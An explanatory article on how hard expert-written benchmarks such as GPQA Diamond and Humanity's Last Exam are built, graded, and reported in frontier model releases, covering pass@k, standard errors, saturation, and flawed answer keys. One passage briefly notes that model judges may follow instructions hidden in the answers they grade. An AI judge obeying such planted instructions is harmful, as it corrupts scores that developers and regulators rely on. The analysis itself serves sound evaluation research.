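# Hard expert-written benchmarks in the release of frontier AI models

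## What expert-written benchmarks are and where a release uses them

An expert-written benchmark is a fixed set of hard tasks that specialists have written or checked, together with the answers or tests used to grade an AI model's work. GPQA Diamond, for example, contains graduate-level science questions, Humanity's Last Exam covers more than a hundred academic subjects, and FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run benchmarks like these on a new model before they release it. They publish the results as percentages, both in the documents that describe the model's risks and in the announcements that present the model to customers.

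### From a question to a percentage

Suppose a chemist writing a question for a new benchmark asks how many signals appear in the carbon-13 NMR spectrum of adamantane-1,3-dicarboxylic acid. Carbon-13 NMR gives one signal for each distinct kind of carbon position in a molecule. This molecule has twelve carbon atoms, but its symmetry makes several of them equivalent, so the spectrum shows only six signals.

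*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) required contributors to submit the question text, the correct answer, a detailed solution, the academic subject, and their name and institution. The solution lets a reviewer check the reasoning, which an answer such as "6" does not show. The correct answer is then added to the answer key, which holds the reference answers to all the questions.

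Before any human reviewed a submission, Phan and colleagues tested it on several leading models and rejected it if the models could solve it. The chemist's question is probably too easy to pass this step, but suppose it does. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve the question in one round and decided in a second whether it belonged in the final set. A reviewer might tell the chemist to add "proton-decoupled", because without decoupling, the hydrogen atoms split the signals and a careful reader could count more than six. As a rule of thumb for this stage, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests that a task is good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether a response passes.

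To test a model, an evaluator puts the question into a prompt with instructions that stay the same for every question. Phan and colleagues instruct the model to give explicit reasoning and then a final answer. The model writes a few paragraphs about symmetry and ends with "six". A grader compares this with the answer key and records a 1 or a 0. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that Humanity's Last Exam, like most such tests, gives no credit for "I don't know". A model therefore loses nothing on the test's main measure by guessing.

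Models generate text with some randomness, and the same question can come out right on one run and wrong on the next. Evaluators therefore repeat the test. The research institute Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks itself, gives 8 to 32 runs as the usual number for tests like GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. The headline figure is normally pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, averaged over the runs:

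pass@1 = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / (N × k)

Here N is the number of questions, k the number of runs, and cᵢ the number of correct responses to question i. With 200 questions and four runs, 612 correct responses out of 800 give 76.5%. Another measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, which makes the model look better. If each attempt at the chemist's question has a 75% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three attempts is correct is about 98%, while the chance that all three are correct is about 42%.

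### Multiple choice, model judges and automatic tests

The chemist could have offered five options: 5, 6, 7, 10 and 12. Anyone who ignored the symmetry would choose 12, and anyone who forgot the carbon atoms in the acid groups would choose 5. A short program could then grade each response by matching patterns to find the letter of the chosen option. Evaluators' choices about grading still affect the score. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early literacy, uses six patterns, passes whatever they miss to a language model, and excludes any response that is still unreadable. Counting those responses as wrong would give the same model a lower score.

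The answer options are a bigger weakness. Random guessing earns 20% on five-option questions, and a model can sometimes find the right answer by ruling out the others, even if it couldn't produce that answer itself. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) removed the options from GPQA Diamond, let models answer freely, and had a second model compare each response with the correct option. The second model's verdicts agreed with human graders more closely than multiple-choice scores did.

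A second model acts as a judge. About three quarters of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam ask for a short exact answer, and Phan and colleagues used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to decide whether a response matched the key, so that a decimal and the equivalent fraction count as the same answer. The judge doesn't need to know chemistry to match "six" with 6. In the answer-matching experiments, even small models given the reference answer agreed with human graders almost as closely as the humans agreed with one another.

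*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges tend to give credit to wrong responses when they have no reference answer. When they do have one, they may reject correct responses that the answer key omits. The evaluators of early literacy ran into this during development, when many models kept giving a valid synonym that was missing from the answer list. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, lists further problems with grading long free-text answers. Judges can grade inconsistently between runs, favour longer answers, and follow instructions hidden in the answer they are grading. A benchmark whose answers are single numbers avoids many of these problems, but it has to leave out every question that has no such answer.

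Programming benchmarks can do without a reference text. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real bug reports from open-source software projects and runs each project's own tests on the model's repair. Anthropic's engineers write that a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others. Any working solution should count, however unusual, but a test may check for something the task never mentioned. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found a task that required the model to write a script but didn't specify where to save it, though the tests checked only one location. Anthropic's engineers therefore consider a task more likely to be broken than hard if a leading model fails it on every one of many attempts.

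### The harness and reasoning effort

The harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory and limits on attempts that surround a model during a test. For the chemist's question, it is little more than a prompt and a program that sends it. For a software task, it includes the means to open files, run commands and keep notes. It matters a great deal there, so the score reflects both the model and the harness. Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone shifted results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The computer running the test can also affect the result. Anthropic engineers say a momentary spike in memory use can shut down a run that would otherwise have succeeded, and they ran Terminal-Bench under six different allocations of computing resources to measure the effect.

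Reasoning effort is a setting for how much computation a model uses before it answers. More effort usually means a longer chain of intermediate reasoning, a higher bill and, on hard questions, a better score. Effort can also change which model ranks first. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, when it ran at its "max" setting. At the lower "xhigh" setting, it was level with its rivals at 62 points, as the blogger thezvi observed in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The setting can also fail unnoticed. Epoch AI found a cloud service that never received the effort setting for one open model, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

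### Where the tests come in, from training to launch

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints or snapshots, during training. Running the same benchmark on successive checkpoints shows whether the model is improving and at what. Developers can also start testing for dangerous abilities at this stage. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had records of such tests from two partly trained snapshots of the model as well as from the final one.

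The formal safety evaluation comes next. It follows the developer's safety framework, a published policy that calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 for abilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons, the ability to automate AI research, and the risk of serious misbehaviour by the model itself. The company concluded in the model's *System Card* (2026) that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond its most capable model. Question-and-answer scores carry more weight in some of these conclusions than in others, and the biology and chemistry tests show this best.

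Evaluators can't tell from a score alone whether a model refused to answer or was unable to. Anthropic gets around this by testing a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign, the fully trained model refused, so only the helpful-only version's result was evidence about ability. Anthropic found that this version fell well short of running a campaign unaided.

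The results go into a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capability and safety evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 assesses the model's capabilities in detail, then reports a wide range of safety tests. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 covers both within a few lines. It opens with gains over the previous model at multi-step tasks, then rates the risk of misbehaviour as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

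On launch day, the developer puts a small selection of the scores in the announcement, usually in a table that compares the new model with its competitors. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 gave it 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. This score is self-reported, meaning that the company that sells the model also measured it. The developer also chooses which benchmarks to include. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), which compared three families of models, found that the benchmarks differed between families and even between successive models in the same family, which makes progress hard to follow from launch tables alone.

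After the launch, outsiders can repeat the tests. Epoch AI does this with the same documented settings for every model, and on GPQA Diamond it has found that developers' figures match those of independent runs. Repeating a test can be difficult, especially with open models, which many companies host. Some hosts return empty or truncated responses, and an evaluator who scores these as failures will publish too low a number. Developers also use outside scores to promote their models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes the Artificial Analysis index as an independent scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite.

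A benchmark score can help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and it can also help sell the model. A company that wants to ship benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous ability, because a low score means fewer restrictions, but it wants a high score in the launch table. Sometimes a single result serves both purposes. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released, and named the test sets on which Mythos 5.1 far outscored an earlier model. Those results could give a security firm a reason to buy access and a regulator a reason to limit it.

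### Why the tests keep getting harder

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, so that its score overstates its ability. If someone posted the chemist's question online with its solution, a later model could recall "6" without considering the symmetry. A model with web access could also find the page during the test, which is called search-time contamination. A holdout set is a group of questions that the benchmark's makers withhold from developers so that the makers can check a score independently. If a model does much better on the public questions than on comparable withheld ones, it has probably seen the public ones, or its developer has tuned it to them. Saturation occurs when top models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

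Harder tests keep appearing mainly because models saturate the old ones. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (Epoch AI, May 2026) describes the classic recipe for a reasoning benchmark as text-only tasks with easily graded answers, which human experts can solve within several hours. The post, from a newsletter whose contents Epoch AI does not necessarily endorse as an institution, calls this recipe obsolete because models now do well on almost anything that fits it, and uses GPQA as its main example. A harder test has to depart from the recipe in at least one way. It can add images, set much longer tasks, accept work that only human judges can grade, or pose problems that no human has yet solved. On an image task from Epoch AI's staff, matching labelled furniture parts to steps in the assembly manual, the best models managed only about 40%. Each of these changes makes a test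 take more time and money. "Obsolete" may be a little strong for tests that already exist. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the institute's benchmarking team, notes that GPQA lasted about two years and argues that even a test which models saturate on the day it appears tells people something about what they can do. Such a test is of little use for choosing between the newest models, however, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists both GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam among its "legacy" evaluations.

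## GPQA Diamond: how a score is computed and how precise it is

David Rein and colleagues published *GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark* in 2023 for research on scalable oversight. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes scalable oversight as methods that let people judge a model's work even when they can no longer verify it directly. "Google-proof" means that a capable person with a search engine still can't find the answers.

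In one such method, debate, two models argue for different answers to a judge who knows less than they do. To test whether debate works, a researcher needs questions that the judge can't answer alone but whose correct answers someone else knows. Graduate-level science suits this well because a biologist can judge a debate about quantum mechanics while a physicist supplies the correct answer. The questions also had to stay difficult for some time. Belshaw's *GPQA is difficult enough to be useful for scalable oversight research* describes them as hard enough for work on future models well beyond the best public ones of the day.

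### The 448 questions and the Diamond set

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 questions, each with four options, so random guessing would average 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after allowing for mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields reached 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on average.

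The Diamond set consists of 198 questions that separate experts from non-experts especially well. A question qualified if both of the experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-benchmarking company Vals AI, this meant that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly.

This rule makes the original human scores useless as a baseline for Diamond, so an expert baseline requires recruiting new experts. The validating experts got every Diamond question right because Rein and colleagues left out all the others, and the non-experts can't have scored above one in three. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives the figures 65% and 34% directly after the words "198 questions", where a reader could easily mistake them for Diamond scores. A new group of experts would score below 100%, since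 some of the validators must have guessed correctly. An expert with no idea of the answer still picks the right option one time in four.

### OpenAI's comparison with PhD holders

OpenAI recruited such a group for the launch of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The first paragraph of OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) presents o1 as exceeding "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. Further down, OpenAI explains that experts with PhDs answered the Diamond questions and that o1 was the first model to beat them. o1 scored 77.3% on single attempts, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 50.6%.

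The text of the announcement gives neither the number of experts nor their score. A news report quoted on the website Human Progress gives the score as just under 70%, according to OpenAI. That puts o1 ahead of the experts by seven or eight points, or about fifteen questions.

Calling o1 "PhD-level" compares it with different experts in three subjects, and its results differed widely between them. It scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. The biology score is about equal to the experts' overall average and the chemistry score is below it, so o1's lead came from physics. Without the experts' scores by subject, nobody can tell whether o1 beat the chemists at chemistry. OpenAI's percentages fit a split of 93 chemistry, 86 physics and 19 biology questions, so a single biology question moves the biology score by more than five points.

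The size and make-up of the expert group also affect the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a later standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers that use human baselines to report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. For experts, it also requires the specific field, because "expert" alone is hard to interpret, and it warns that small groups give noisy baselines. OpenAI's announcement states only that the experts had PhDs. It does not rule out that physicists answered chemistry questions, which would have lowered the baseline.

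OpenAI itself cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD holder in all respects, only more proficient at some problems that a PhD holder would be expected to solve. With that caveat, the claim is reasonable. It concerns multiple-choice questions in three sciences and compares o1 with a group of unstated size. It doesn't cover designing experiments or noticing that a result is wrong, which take up much of a working scientist's time.

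### From a response to a score

Vals AI prompts the model to reason step by step and finish with the words "The correct answer is", followed by a letter. A program searches the response for that phrase. If a model doesn't follow this format, a correct answer may get no credit. Epoch AI, which grades by a similarly strict rule, measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat, an older open model, and 13% for open-mistral-7b. Both scores are well below the 25% expected from guessing, and Epoch AI attributes them to poor formatting.

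Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*, which tests compressed versions of models, uses five attempts at each of the 198 questions and computes pass@1 from the 990 answers. The same answers could also yield several other measures. If pᵢ is the model's chance of answering question i correctly on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@1 = average of pᵢ

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

pass^k = average of pᵢ^k

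Unlike pass@k, pass^k gives credit for a question only if all k attempts succeed. Suppose a model gets four of its five attempts at a question right, which contributes 0.8 to pass@1. All ten possible pairs of attempts contain at least one correct answer, but only six contain two, so the question contributes 1.0 to pass@2 and 0.6 to pass^2.

Majority vote grades only the answer that the model gives most often. OpenAI's chart for o1 showed the majority-vote score over 64 attempts as a shaded extension of each bar. The table below compares two imaginary models with the same pass@1 on a test of 200 questions.

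| Measure | Model A: always right on 150 questions, never on the other 50 | Model B: right three times in four on every question |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 75% | 75% |
| Majority vote over 64 attempts | 75% | nearly 100% |
| pass@4 | 75% | 99.6% |
| pass^4 | 75% | 31.6% |

Majority voting raises a model's score when its errors vary between attempts, but not when it keeps giving the same wrong answer. It raised GPT-4o from 50.6% to 56.1% but o1 only from 77.3% to 78.0%, so o1 probably repeated most of its errors. In biology the vote slightly lowered o1's score, which happens when the most frequent answer to a question is wrong and occasional correct answers no longer count. The news report on Human Progress seems to mix majority-vote and single-attempt scores. It gave o1 78% overall, which matches the majority vote, and 93% in physics, which matches the single attempts. OpenAI's table may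 also contain an error. It lists 78.3% by majority vote for o1-preview, the early version, but the three subject scores beside it average only about 74% when weighted by the number of questions.

### What pass@1 hides

If a developer publishes only pass@1, readers cannot tell Model A from Model B. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built at Google DeepMind to measure this difference. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, and its questions are elementary. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

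Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related variants. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the prompts include an image and that Google DeepMind keeps 432 private. The main measure, family pass^4, counts a family as solved only if the model gets all four variants right across repeated attempts. A more lenient measure, family pass@4, allows retries.

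Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five scored between 96% and 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4. Their family pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. These models solved every family at least once, but on average they also made at least one error in about one family in seven. Across all 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Miscounted objects alone accounted for 23%, according to Rojas.

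Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models, among them Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, failed it at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to a human. The results therefore don't measure how often models fail ordinary simple questions. The filter also favours questions that models answer inconsistently, which probably widens the gap. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress by the leading models over the preceding six months. Still, the experiment shows that a model with a pass@1 in the high nineties can be quite inconsistent.

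GPQA Diamond scores leave the same uncertainty. A model with a pass@1 of 96% may miss the same eight questions every time, in which case its pass^5 is also 96%. If it instead has a 96% chance on every question, its pass^5 is about 82%. Liquid AI's five attempts would be enough to distinguish the two cases, but it publishes pass@1. The difference matters most when a model works through many steps without supervision. Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks. This is correct for long tasks, because if a single error ruins the task and errors are independent, the chance of success falls below half after 17 steps at 96% accuracy and after 35 steps at 98%.

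### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool that its writers might have produced. A model's underlying skill is its average over the whole pool. The standard error measures how far a score on n questions typically falls from that average. When each answer counts as 0 or 1, the formula is:

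SE = √( s × (1 − s) / n )

The standard error of a score is √(s(1 − s) / n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 96% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, this is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 198) = 0.0139, or about 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 93.3% to 98.7%. If one model scores 96.0% and another 95.3%, the 0.7-point lead is half of one standard error and amounts to one or two questions.

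GPT-6 Astra leads the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with 96.3% at its "xhigh" effort setting and 96.1% at "max", followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 95.3%. The higher effort setting, "max", scored lower by the equivalent of less than half a question. A developer that tries several settings and publishes the best score will count some noise as ability.

Running the test more often helps, but only up to a point. Miller splits the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, into two parts:

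variance = (V + W/K) / n

V measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, W is the average variation between attempts at the same question, and K is the number of attempts. More attempts reduce only the part of the error that comes from W. In Miller's example, the model's chances of success on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. On 198 questions, the standard error is then 3.6 points with one attempt per question and 2.5 points with four, and it cannot fall below 2.1 points however many attempts are made. Reducing it further would require more questions, but Diamond has a fixed set of 198.

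When a model attempts each question several times, Miller advises averaging the attempts at each question first and then computing the standard error across the 198 averages. A common mistake is to treat repeated attempts as new questions. With Liquid AI's 990 answers, putting n = 990 into the first formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points at 96%. If the model always misses the same eight questions, the four extra attempts at each question add no information, and the true standard error is still 1.4 points. Published standard errors are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing from the same year, which found the standard errors in typical evaluation software to be 40 to 60% too small. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a program for computing these errors, one model's scores on two runs can differ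 by more than the reported gap between two models.

Specialists wrote GPQA's questions, and Rein and colleagues selected them by a rule designed to find hard ones, so the questions are not a random sample. Someone who cares only about these 198 questions can leave V out, and sixteen attempts at each will then give a very precise score. But the launch claims are about ability in science, so V has to stay in to account for uncertainty about other questions of the same kind.

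### Why paired comparison is more precise

If two developers each publish a score and a standard error, a reader can combine the errors to get the error of the difference:

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

For scores of 96.0% and 95.3%, the combined error is about 2.1 points. The 95% interval for the lead runs from −3.3 to +4.7 points, so either model could be better. The same calculation casts some doubt on o1's lead over the PhD holders. If OpenAI had one expert answer and one o1 answer for each question, the combined error would be about 4.4 points, and the 95% interval for a lead of seven or eight points would include zero.

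This method ignores the fact that both sides answered the same questions. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so an unlucky choice of questions lowers both scores together and mostly cancels out of the difference. Miller therefore recommends computing the difference on each question and then the error of those differences. The result is equivalent to:

SE(paired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

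Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across the questions. With r = 0.5, the error of the difference falls from 2.1 points to about 1.5. The interval for a lead of 0.7 points narrows to between −2.1 and +3.5, but still includes zero.

Suppose Model A answers 190 of the 198 questions correctly and Model B answers 189, with one attempt each, and seven of the questions they miss are the same. Model A also misses one that Model B gets right, and Model B misses two that Model A gets right. The models have the same result on the other 195 questions, so only these three distinguish them. Three tosses of a fair coin always split at least as unevenly as two to one, so chance can easily explain Model A's lead. Under this kind of test, called a sign test, the smallest lead that could pass the usual 5% threshold is six questions, or three percentage points, and only if the trailing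 model gets no question right that the leader misses.

A paired comparison needs each model's result on every question, but a launch table contains only averages. Epoch AI publishes the individual answers from its own GPQA Diamond runs, so outsiders can use them to compare models question by question. OpenAI had the answers of both o1 and the experts, so it could have made a paired comparison when it launched o1.

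### Epoch AI's check of published scores

Epoch AI used standard errors to check whether developers overstate their scores on GPQA Diamond. For each of eight developers, it took the best-performing model released between 2023 and 2025 that Epoch AI had also tested. It collected the published scores from papers, blog posts and model documentation, and compared each with the average of its own runs.

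A z-test compares the published score with Epoch AI's score by dividing the gap between them by Epoch AI's standard error. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 would be significant at the 5% level. The p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least that large by chance alone.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error (points) | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
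| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

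None of the eight differences is significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The data rule out large inflation for these models but are much weaker evidence against small inflation, because with a standard error of 2.7 points, a published score has to be off by more than five points for the difference to be significant. Epoch AI mentions that a developer could inflate its score by reporting a majority vote as a single attempt, and found no evidence of this. The test would probably not detect this practice for a strong model, since majority voting added only 0.7 points to o1's score.

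The standard errors are also too large for this comparison. Errors of two to three points mostly reflect uncertainty about which questions are on the test, but Epoch AI and the developers used the same 198 questions, so that uncertainty cancels. The remaining error comes from variation between attempts, and is at most about 0.6 points for a model like GPT-5 over sixteen attempts per question, Epoch AI's usual number. Developers rarely publish the matching figure for their own runs, so readers usually can't use this smaller error to compare the scores properly.

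Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's. One of the two lower scores, for Mistral Large, came from a third party whose result Mistral had endorsed. Developers measured the other seven themselves, and these seven scores average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. If each were equally likely to be higher or lower, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur one time in eight, so it could easily be chance. It could also come from Epoch AI's settings, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its method would not reveal a bias in its own evaluations. Vals AI's scores of 85.6% for GPT-5, 69.4% for Llama 4 Maverick and 88.1% for Grok 4 lend some support to this second explanation, because all three are closer to the developers' figures than to Epoch AI's.

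Taking one model per developer leaves out at least one clear mismatch. Anthropic claimed 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. That gap gives a z of 3.3, far beyond the threshold. Vals AI reports 59.3% for a model it lists as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet Latest". Epoch AI suspects that different evaluation settings explain the gap. Nobody can trace the cause without knowing the prompt and the temperature (a setting for how much randomness enters a model's responses), which Epoch AI notes that evaluators often don't report.

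### Saturation

Vals AI's table shows how quickly scores approached 100%. GPT-3.5 scored 30.6%, barely above guessing. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 50.3%, o1 73.2% and GPT-5 85.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, scored 95.45%, and no later model in the table had passed it by 1 September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 95.20%. Vals AI uses two prompts, one of which includes five worked examples, and its scores are consistent with averaging one run per prompt. If so, first and second place differ by one answer out of 396.

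Seventeen models are within about three points of the top score. GPT-5.6 Luna ties with Gemini 3 Pro at 91.67% but costs a tenth as much per unit of text, so the test no longer separates cheap models from expensive ones very well.

Models may have little left to gain if some of the reference answers are wrong. With seven wrong answers in the key, for example, a model that answered all 198 questions correctly would score only 96.5%, and GPT-6 Astra already scores 96.3%. Vals AI has archived the benchmark because it considers performance saturated. It keeps the old results online but no longer tests new models on it.

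## Humanity's Last Exam: how hard questions are made and how many are wrong

Humanity's Last Exam is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations. Its questions were chosen by how badly AI models did on them, whereas Rein and colleagues chose the GPQA Diamond questions by how well people answered them. Choosing questions that models fail makes the first scores low almost regardless of how able the models are. It also gathers questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

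### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Phan and colleagues' paper on the exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, January 2026), describes a $500,000 prize pool that paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. According to SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026), Tung Nguyen, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, contributed 73 of the public questions, which is almost 3% of the exam.

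Each question needed a short, unambiguous answer that a quick web search would not turn up. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers banned open-ended questions. They also banned anything related to weapons of mass destruction, so a high score on the exam's biology or chemistry questions is at best indirect evidence that a model has dangerous knowledge.

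GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 screened each question before submission, and o1-mini and o1-preview also screened questions without an image. A short-answer question qualified only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

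The first round of human review narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates, with one to three reviews per question, and the second round produced the final set. Reviewers checked whether each question followed the guidelines, but the organisers did not expect them to verify the whole solution, because many questions were too specialised. An error in a writer's solution could therefore pass both rounds.

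Scale AI announced 3,000 questions when the exam launched in January 2025. The organisers then ran a bug bounty, inviting outsiders to report errors until 21 March. They checked each report by hand and consulted the question's author where that made sense. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Some replacements came from a backup pool, and the organisers finalised the exam at 2,500 questions on 3 April 2025, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*. Models scored about the same on the final set as on the original.

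Mathematics accounts for 41% of the final exam, biology and medicine for 11%, and chemistry for 7%. The organisers also keep a private holdout set.

### Why the first scores were low

Suppose writers produce 1,000 questions and an old model can answer 700 of them. The organisers keep the 300 that it fails. The old model then scores 0% on the exam, although it could answer 70% of the original questions.

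Now suppose a new model can also answer 700 of the 1,000 questions, but a slightly different 700. It answers 600 that the old model answered and 100 that the old model failed. On the exam it scores 100 out of 300, or 33%. The score has risen by 33 points even though ability hasn't changed. If the organisers had filtered with the new model instead, the old one would have scored 33% and the new one 0%.

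Chance has a similar effect. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, it has a 50% chance of getting it wrong during filtering and then a 50% chance of getting it right in the real test. Phan and colleagues say this is why the filtering models scored above zero. They also write that the low scores are partly by design, and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

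The filter probably explains a few points of the later rise in scores. Among the models used in the filter, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that was not used in the filter, scored 8.5% on the questions without images, and Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after the exam, scored 7.8%. If the questions were hard mainly because they were chosen to defeat the filter's models, both should have done much better than o1.

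That rise was much larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 21.6% and GPT-5 25.3%, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports 48.4% for Gemini 3 Deep Think by 12 February 2026. The exam's makers had thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Most of the rise must come from greater ability or from exposure to the public questions, and Phan and colleagues list the later models separately because their developers had access to the exam. But the filter still distorts comparisons that use multiples, since going from 2.7% to 8.0% triples a score with only about five more correct answers per hundred questions.

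### How the filter collects wrong answers

A question with a wrong answer in the key passes the filter easily. Models that solve it correctly don't match the key, and models that fail to solve it rarely make the same mistake as the writer. If e is the share of wrong keys among the questions that writers try, and a is the share of sound questions that the filter removes, the share of wrong keys among the survivors is:

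e / ( e + (1 − e) × (1 − a) )

If 5% of questions have wrong keys, and a filter removes 80% of the sound questions but none of the wrong ones, 21% of the questions that remain have wrong keys. If 3% of the exam's 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of them got through, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 16%. This is a rough illustration, because writers could revise a question and try again, so the attempts include several versions of the same question. Human review also removed some errors afterwards.

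*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark paper, gives evidence that errors are more common among the questions models fail. Auditors re-examined the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had answered correctly. They wanted to change or remove 16 of the hard questions and 5 of the easy ones.

A computer science question from Humanity's Last Exam shows how this happens. It was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose the next words and a target model accept or reject them. The question was what share of proposals the target would accept if both were the same model. The key gave a share below 1, on the grounds that graphics processors produce tiny numerical differences. In theory, the chance of acceptance is the target's probability for a word divided by the draft's, up to a maximum of 1, so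 for identical models it is exactly 1. A model that gave the theoretical answer got no credit. The exam's judging prompt forbids the judge to argue for any answer other than the one in the key.

### What the audits found

Before the release, Phan and colleagues recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. Organisers, question authors and auditors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The organisers then removed or revised similar questions across the exam, such as those that relied on rounded numbers, and audited a new sample of 200. They estimate a final "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4%. With a sample of this size, the true rate could easily be between 10% and 20%. Students may also miss errors that only a specialist would notice.

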